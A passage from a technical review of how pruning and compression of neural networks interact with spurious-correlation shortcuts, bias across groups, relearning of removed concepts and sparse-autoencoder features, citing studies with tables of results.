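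The objection also held in Michaud and colleagues' 2025 experiment with the language model Llama-3.2-1B, where random pruning eventually did as well as pruning by attribution scores. But that model has only about a billion weights, and few people can afford to retrain the largest models for long. For those models, performance right after pruning matters more, and the choice of score can decide whether the pruned model works at all. The choice can also matter more when there is too little data for fine-tuning. Relevance propagation had its clearest lead when Yeom and colleagues did no fine-tuning.

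Distillation can also restore a pruned network. The network learns to match the original's outputs instead of labels, so it can use unlabelled data. SparseGPT does something similar one layer at a time. However, the pruned network also learns to match the original's mistakes. If the original gives a gull in a forest a 0.3 probability of being a waterbird, the pruned network learns to do the same. Distillation is therefore a poor way to repair a network after removing a shortcut, unless the shortcut is also switched off in the original during distillation.

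### Fine-tuning the whole network without group labels

Engineers often know the class of each training example but not its spurious attribute. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) examines how well balancing only the classes works. Three common ways to do this are deleting examples from the larger class, drawing examples from the smaller class more often, and counting errors on the smaller class more heavily.

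On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training when the classes were balanced by sampling the smaller class more often or by weighting its examples more heavily. It ended up no better than with unbalanced classes. In CelebA, dark-haired people outnumber blond people by 5.7 to 1, and blond men make up only about 1 per cent of the pictures. To balance the classes by sampling, training has to repeat each picture of a blond man nearly six times as often as each picture of a dark-haired person. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the network memorises the pictures of blond men instead of learning what they have in common. Stopping the training at the right moment seemed to prevent most of the collapse, but finding that moment normally requires group labels.

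Deleting examples from the larger class to balance the classes worked well on CelebA. It keeps every blond man and raises their share of the data to about 3 per cent. It did harm on Waterbirds because one of the rare groups, landbirds on water, belongs to the larger class. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1, so balancing the classes cuts that group from 184 pictures to about 56.

LaBonte and colleagues therefore combined two of the methods. They deleted examples from the larger class until it was, for example, twice the size of the smaller one, then made up the remaining difference by drawing from the smaller class more often. This gave the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1 per cent) and CivilComments (77.6), while deletion alone remained best on CelebA (74.1). To choose between the methods without group labels, they used accuracy on the worst class instead of the worst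 group, which led to the same choice on all three datasets as group labels would have.

Larger pretrained models generally did better on the worst group, but only when the classes were suitably balanced. With unbalanced classes or an unsuitable balancing method, making the model larger either didn't help or made results worse.

The figures for Waterbirds and CelebA are well below the 92.9 and 88.3 per cent that Kirichenko and colleagues reported for last-layer retraining. The two groups used different networks and training settings, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much group labels help. Some gap is expected, though, because balancing the numbers of waterbirds and landbirds doesn't remove the link between birds and backgrounds.

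### Whether removed concepts return

Fine-tuning a pruned network may bring back what the pruning removed. Lo and colleagues tested this on small language models that they had trained to find names of people, places and organisations in news text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently each neuron responded to place names and to other words, deleted the top half, and retrained the model on the same task. As a control, they deleted a random half of the neurons in one model, DistilGPT2.

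The table shows the models' F1 scores for finding names of all kinds. F1 accounts for both missed names and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
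| After 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all its ability and regained it within two epochs. Before retraining, the neurons that responded most to place names were concentrated in the last layer. Afterward, such neurons were most common two layers earlier. Lo and colleagues suggest that some neurons were "primed" to respond to place names because they already responded to something related. One neuron originally responded most to words such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs its top words included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and after eight they mixed old and new, including "Bronze" and "Maltese". Lo and colleagues caution that the link between a neuron's old and new roles is not clear-cut.

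The results for DistilGPT2 are harder to interpret. Deleting the supposed place-name neurons did much less damage than deleting random ones, so the ranking probably missed many of the neurons the task depended on. The final scores were above the starting level, but this doesn't show special resilience, because the original model had trained on the task for only three epochs and might have improved just as much with eight more.

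Even for DistilBERT, the experiment tests relearning under favourable conditions. The retraining data contained thousands of labelled place names, and the model could not do the task without recognising them. Fine-tuning on the original data after deleting a shortcut also rewards relearning, because the shortcut still predicts the label there. The result is weaker evidence about concepts that the new training data doesn't reward. Michaud and colleagues came closer to that case with artificial tasks, where part of the unwanted skill often returned anyway.

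An engineer can reduce the pressure to relearn unwanted features by changing the data. Last-layer retraining does this with balanced groups, and augmentative ClArC does it by adding the artefact to other classes. Without such data, the engineer can keep the unwanted features switched off during retraining, as in SHIFT. The classifier then can't use those features, but it may still get the same information from others. Pruning alone gives less protection, since fine-tuning can change all the remaining weights. The neuron that learned to recognise Damascus survived pruning because it responded most strongly to something other than place names.

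## Audits of pruned models: what compression does to features and to bias

A pruned network can recover its average accuracy and still handle some inputs differently than it did before pruning. Several groups have audited networks pruned by ordinary methods, which don't try to remove shortcuts, to find out what changed besides average accuracy.

### Which classes and groups lose most

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for each level of pruning, gradually setting the smallest weights to zero during training. For each of the 1,000 classes, they tested whether accuracy had changed significantly more or less than average.

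| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Classes that changed differently from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

About 50 classes would pass this test by chance, so the result at 30 per cent means little, but chance can't explain the larger counts. Some classes did better than the average, though the typical loss was far larger than the typical gain. Quantization seemed to do less damage than pruning. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 affected 119 or 144 classes, depending on the method, while deleting 70 per cent of the weights, which saves roughly as much memory, affected 372.

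Hooker and colleagues also collected the test images that most pruned copies classified differently from most unpruned ones. At 90 per cent pruning, these made up about a tenth of the test set. They were already hard for the unpruned network, which classified only 40 per cent of a sample correctly. People who examined a mix of these and other test images found the official label wrong or inadequate for 20 per cent of these images and 9 per cent of the others. Some of the accuracy lost through pruning is therefore only agreement with doubtful labels.

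Compression can also make networks less accurate for particular groups of people. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA. The table shows the networks' error rates for each group, with the last column calculated from the relative increases they report.

| Group | Error, unpruned | Relative increase | Error, 95% of weights removed |
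|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 19.1% | 40.3% | 26.8% |
| Blond men | 62.7% | 8.4% | 67.9% |
| Women who are not blond | 4.1% | 6.3% | 4.4% |
| Men who are not blond | 0.9% | 49.5% | 1.4% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the last row, men who are not blond, whose error rate rose by half. But this is a large group, and the rise is only half a percentage point. Blond men, the rare group at 0.85 per cent of the training pictures, lost 5 points of accuracy, while blond women, at 14 per cent, lost nearly 8. Both losses are far above the average of 1.3 points. The study therefore supports the claim that an average understates the damage to some groups, but not that the rarest group always loses the most points.

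### Careful pruning does less harm

Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, got better results on the same photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 for a long time to predict all 40 CelebA attributes at once, and removed the smallest weights in the whole network instead of a fixed share from each layer. At 95 per cent pruning, average accuracy had risen from 90.4 to 91.3 per cent.

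They measured bias amplification. For an attribute that is more common among men, it is

(men's share of the people the network labels with the attribute) − (men's share of the people who have it)

If 80 of the 100 people with a double chin are men, and 85 of the 100 people the network labels as having one are men, the bias amplification is 0.05, close to the unpruned network's actual value for this attribute. Bias amplification did not increase substantially until pruning had removed 90 to 95 per cent of the weights. Beyond that, it increased for some attributes, and the networks' predictions also became less certain.

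Unpruned networks trained on a single attribute amplified bias more than those trained on all 40 (0.15 versus 0.04 for "oval face" and gender). Hooker and colleagues' networks learned only hair colour, which may partly explain why they did worse. The two studies also measured different things. A network that missed half of all blond people, men and women alike, would have a bias amplification of zero.

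### Tracing the damage to a circuit

Later work has examined the network's internals to find out why pruning harms some classes. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) studied DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for a small set of activations that could reproduce the network's decisions about that class with every other activation fixed at its average. These class circuits contained about 15 per cent of the network's 74,160 activations.

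Zhang then removed 70 per cent of the weights with Wanda and, without fine-tuning, restored some of them. Restoring those in a class's own circuit, a few per cent of the weights in the network's layers, undid 93 per cent of the damage, summed over classes. Restoring the same number from other classes' circuits or from random places undid at most 42 per cent. Accuracy on American alligators had fallen from 92 to 48 per cent, and restoring the circuit's weights brought it back to 92.

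This is good evidence that knowledge of circuits can improve pruning. The best of five ordinary importance scores, computed on pictures of the class in question, undid only 65 per cent of the damage. An engineer could presumably protect an important class by exempting its circuit from pruning. But each class needs its own circuit search, and protecting a circuit would also protect any shortcut in it. Pruning by attribution scores tends to protect shortcuts too.

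Classes with larger circuits also lost more accuracy when Zhang removed 90 per cent of the weights and fine-tuned the network, with a correlation of about 0.4. After Zhang controlled for six other factors, including the number of training images and the original network's uncertainty, the correlation weakened in some of the pruned networks but did not disappear.

### Which features survive

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, asked which features remain in a pruned language model. They trained one SAE on the original model's activations and another on the pruned model's. They counted an original feature as surviving if its direction and a direction in the pruned model's SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They did no fine-tuning.

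| Model and weights removed | Features surviving, magnitude | Features surviving, Wanda | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, magnitude | Perplexity, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% | 52.1% | 66.9% | 64 | 333 | 822 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 30% | 21.3% | 79.4% | 410 | 2,359 | 489 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 17.7 | 2,583 | 53.1 |

Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning in every case, by a factor of up to 3.7 on Gemma 2. However, a high survival rate doesn't mean the model still works. On Gemma 3, Wanda left the model with much worse perplexity than magnitude pruning did, even though it kept more features.

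Surprisingly, rarely active features survived pruning best. When magnitude pruning removed 30 per cent of Gemma 3's weights, 76 per cent of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15 per cent of the most common fifth. When Wanda removed half of Llama's weights, the figures were 91 and 23 per cent. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features share their weights with many others, so pruning is more likely to disturb them.

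Some features may appear to survive pruning only because both SAEs started from the same random directions. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starts shared fewer than 4 per cent of their features, while an SAE for the original model and one for a lightly pruned model shared 50 to 80 per cent. Borobia and colleagues take this gap as evidence that they are measuring real effects of pruning, but it would be strange if changing the random start mattered more than changing the model. The comparisons used one random seed as their reference, so the two SAEs probably began with the same directions. Training adjusts a feature mainly when it is active, so a rare feature may stay near its starting direction in both SAEs and count as a survivor regardless of what pruning did. Training the SAEs for the original and pruned models from different random starts would test this.

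They also tested whether surviving features matter more to the model's output. They removed features one at a time and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed. For Gemma 3, the average was 0.695 for the 100 best-matched features and 0.696 for the 100 worst-matched. They conclude that survival does not predict causal importance.

This test is also doubtful because it replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus one feature, so the measured change includes everything the SAE fails to reproduce. Each SAE used only 64 features per token, out of 9,216 for Gemma 3, so on most tokens the chosen feature was already inactive and removing it changed nothing. The nearly equal averages may therefore mostly reflect the same reconstruction error. Marks and colleagues avoided this problem in SHIFT by keeping the part of the activations that the SAE fails to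 reproduce.

### Rare features and rare groups

The findings that rare features survive pruning best and that pruning hurts uncommon groups can both be correct, because a rare group need not depend on a rare feature. A waterbird on land combines two common features, the bird and the land, and only the combination is rare. The same is true of a blond man.

A feature can also be present but have too little influence on the prediction, like the bird features that the background outweighed in Kirichenko and colleagues' networks. Pruning could change that balance while leaving both feature directions intact. Borobia and colleagues compared directions in language models, whereas Hooker and colleagues counted image classifiers' errors. Accuracy on the group that depends on a feature therefore has to be measured directly, even when the feature survives pruning.

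### Pruning first and editing later

An engineer who has an SAE for the original model may want to prune the model first and remove a shortcut afterwards. Training a new SAE for every pruned version would take a lot of compute.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, found that training a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a pruned model may be unnecessary. They removed half the weights of Gemma-2-2B with the pruning method Wanda, then compared the original SAE with one trained on the pruned model. The new SAE reproduced slightly more of the variance in the residual stream activations (88.3 against 86.7 per cent), but the original scored higher on SAEBench's test of removing spurious correlations. Deleting a quarter of the original SAE's weights hardly changed its results.

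*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) covers more models and pruning methods. The table shows the spurious correlation removal score, multiplied by 100 and averaged over layers, with half the weights removed and ten SAE features ablated.

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 7.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 28.4 | 18.2 | 25.0 | 23.0 |
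| Gemma-2-9B | 32.4 | 23.1 | 29.2 | 27.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 36.2 |

On the two Gemma models, the original SAE kept about 90 per cent of its score after pruning with Wanda but only 64 to 71 per cent after magnitude pruning. On the tiny Pythia model, it lost most of its score with every pruning method.

They explain the weakness of magnitude pruning with a quantity they call perturbation energy:

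ε² = average of ‖ΔW x‖²

Here x is a layer's input and ΔW is the change that pruning makes to its weights, so ε² measures how far pruning moves the layer's output. The paper proves an upper limit on the SAE's reconstruction error that grows with ε². Magnitude pruning ignores x, Wanda accounts for how strong each input is, and SparseGPT also accounts for how the inputs vary together. Wanda did better than SparseGPT on the Gemma models, although by this reasoning SparseGPT should do best.

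Pruning damaged the middle layers most. In layers 9 to 17 of Gemma-2-2B, magnitude pruning lowered the score from 30.5 to 13.0, and Wanda lowered it to 24.0. Gupte and colleagues think damage from earlier layers accumulates there. When they pruned the early layers less and the later ones more, keeping the average amount of pruning the same, perplexity after Wanda pruning fell from 212 to 148, which is still poor.

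These results are encouraging for pruning first, but they depend on a score that Chanin advises against using. A well-fitting SAE also doesn't guarantee a working model. In Borobia and colleagues' experiments, an SAE made for the original Gemma 3 still reproduced 97.6 per cent of the variance after Wanda had removed half the weights, even though the model's perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020. None of these studies fine-tuned the pruned model, and fine-tuning could change its features further.

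### Whether pruned networks are easier to interpret

Pruning an ordinary network after training does not seem to make it easier to understand, although Gao and colleagues found smaller circuits in language models trained with few nonzero weights.

Zhang compared the original vision transformer with pruned versions. Pruning made the weights more modular, so they divided more cleanly into groups with few connections between them. But the class circuits grew slightly, from 15.0 per cent of the activations to between 15.6 and 15.9 per cent. The circuits contained far fewer weights only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. Zhang suggests that a network can organise its computation around sparse weights if they are sparse during training, whereas pruning starts from a computation that is already organised.

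The study also fine-tuned an unpruned network in the same way as the pruned ones, a control that most comparisons lack. One of its measures was how well the most important neurons in the last block separated pictures of their class from other pictures, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Network | Separation |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.853 |
| Fine-tuned, not pruned | 0.773 |
| 70% of weights removed, then fine-tuned | 0.791 |

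Without the middle row, one would conclude that pruning had made the neurons less specific. In fact, fine-tuning accounts for the drop.

von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, used an automatic score on pruned versions of GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1. The score rates how similar the pictures that activate a unit are to one another. It had almost no correlation with the share of weights removed (0.09). But even networks with an accuracy of 0.1 per cent, which is guessing among 1,000 classes, could score highly, so the score is not much help in judging whether somebody could understand a correct decision.

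Pruning can make explanations worse. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models. They used two standard methods to rank the words in a prompt by importance, then measured how much the model's confidence fell when they deleted the top-ranked words. The explanations often became less faithful by this kind of test, and the models' confidence often matched their accuracy less well, even where accuracy did not fall much. Anyone who uses such explanations to look for shortcuts in a pruned model should recheck their faithfulness after pruning.

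### Compressing the picture instead of the network

Another way to save computation is to keep all the weights and process less of each picture. Zawish and Davy (2026) did this with CLIP in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*. CLIP divides a picture into 256 square patches and turns each into a token, and they kept half of these tokens. One method, FastV, keeps the tokens that receive the most attention. Their own method finds the object automatically, blacks out the background and keeps mostly tokens from the object. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

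| Dataset | All tokens | FastV | Background removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.8% | 59.3% | 67.3% |
| UrbanCars | 22.8% | 26.2% | 40.3% |
| CelebA | 79.6% | 75.6% | 64.7% |
| MetaShift | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% |
| ImageNet-9 | 87.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |

Removing the background helped a great deal on the first two datasets, where the background is misleading, but did serious harm on the others. A third method, which keeps the patches most similar to a description such as "a photo of a bird", lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 18.5 per cent. For CLIP, water evidently resembles the description more than the bird does, so the method kept the misleading background.

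Zawish and Davy propose predicting whether removing the background will help by checking whether it matches the description better than the object does. The prediction was right for seven of eight datasets. However, when they expect a misleading background, their procedure labels the region that matches the description less closely as the object. For a dataset like CelebA, it labels the region that matches more closely as the object. As they describe it, this choice largely determines the answer in advance, so the test may only reflect what the researcher already believed about the dataset.

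Removing the background was also slower, taking 55 milliseconds per picture, or about 27 with a faster version, compared with 16 for the uncompressed model. FastV took 12 milliseconds and raised worst-group accuracy on three of the eight datasets but lowered it on two.

### Searching for a less biased subnetwork

Pruning could remove a shortcut directly if a biased network contained a smaller network without the bias. In 2021, Dinghuai Zhang and colleagues reported that such subnetworks exist in models that rely on spurious correlations. Their method learns which weights to keep instead of deleting the smallest ones. In 2023, Park and colleagues pointed out that earlier searches had mostly been guided by unbiased examples, and argued that searching with strongly biased data can fail. Their method needs no group labels, but it emphasizes training examples that seem to contradict the spurious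 correlation. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) continues the search for unbiased subnetworks in ordinarily trained models.

Other corrections face the same obstacle when the data contain no exceptions to the shortcut. A search for the smallest accurate subnetwork could even select one that relies on the shortcut, because recognising the background may need fewer weights than recognising the bird.

A network may memorise the exceptions to a spurious correlation. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that modifying a few critical neurons in networks trained on Waterbirds changed accuracy on the rare groups' training pictures but left accuracy on their test pictures fairly stable. Those neurons apparently stored particular training pictures, so a pruning score computed on training data could be high for them even though they do little for new pictures.

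Making a model smaller and removing its shortcuts are therefore mostly separate jobs. Moderate pruning with good training need not make bias much worse, but extreme pruning can. Pruning serves both aims when somebody chooses what to delete with the shortcut in mind, as in the search for unbiased subnetworks. A large learning rate, which means bigger changes to the weights at each training step, may also serve both aims, as *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports. For a model that is already trained, it seems safer to prune first and correct the shortcut afterwards, because pruning can shift the balance between features that the correction was meant to fix.
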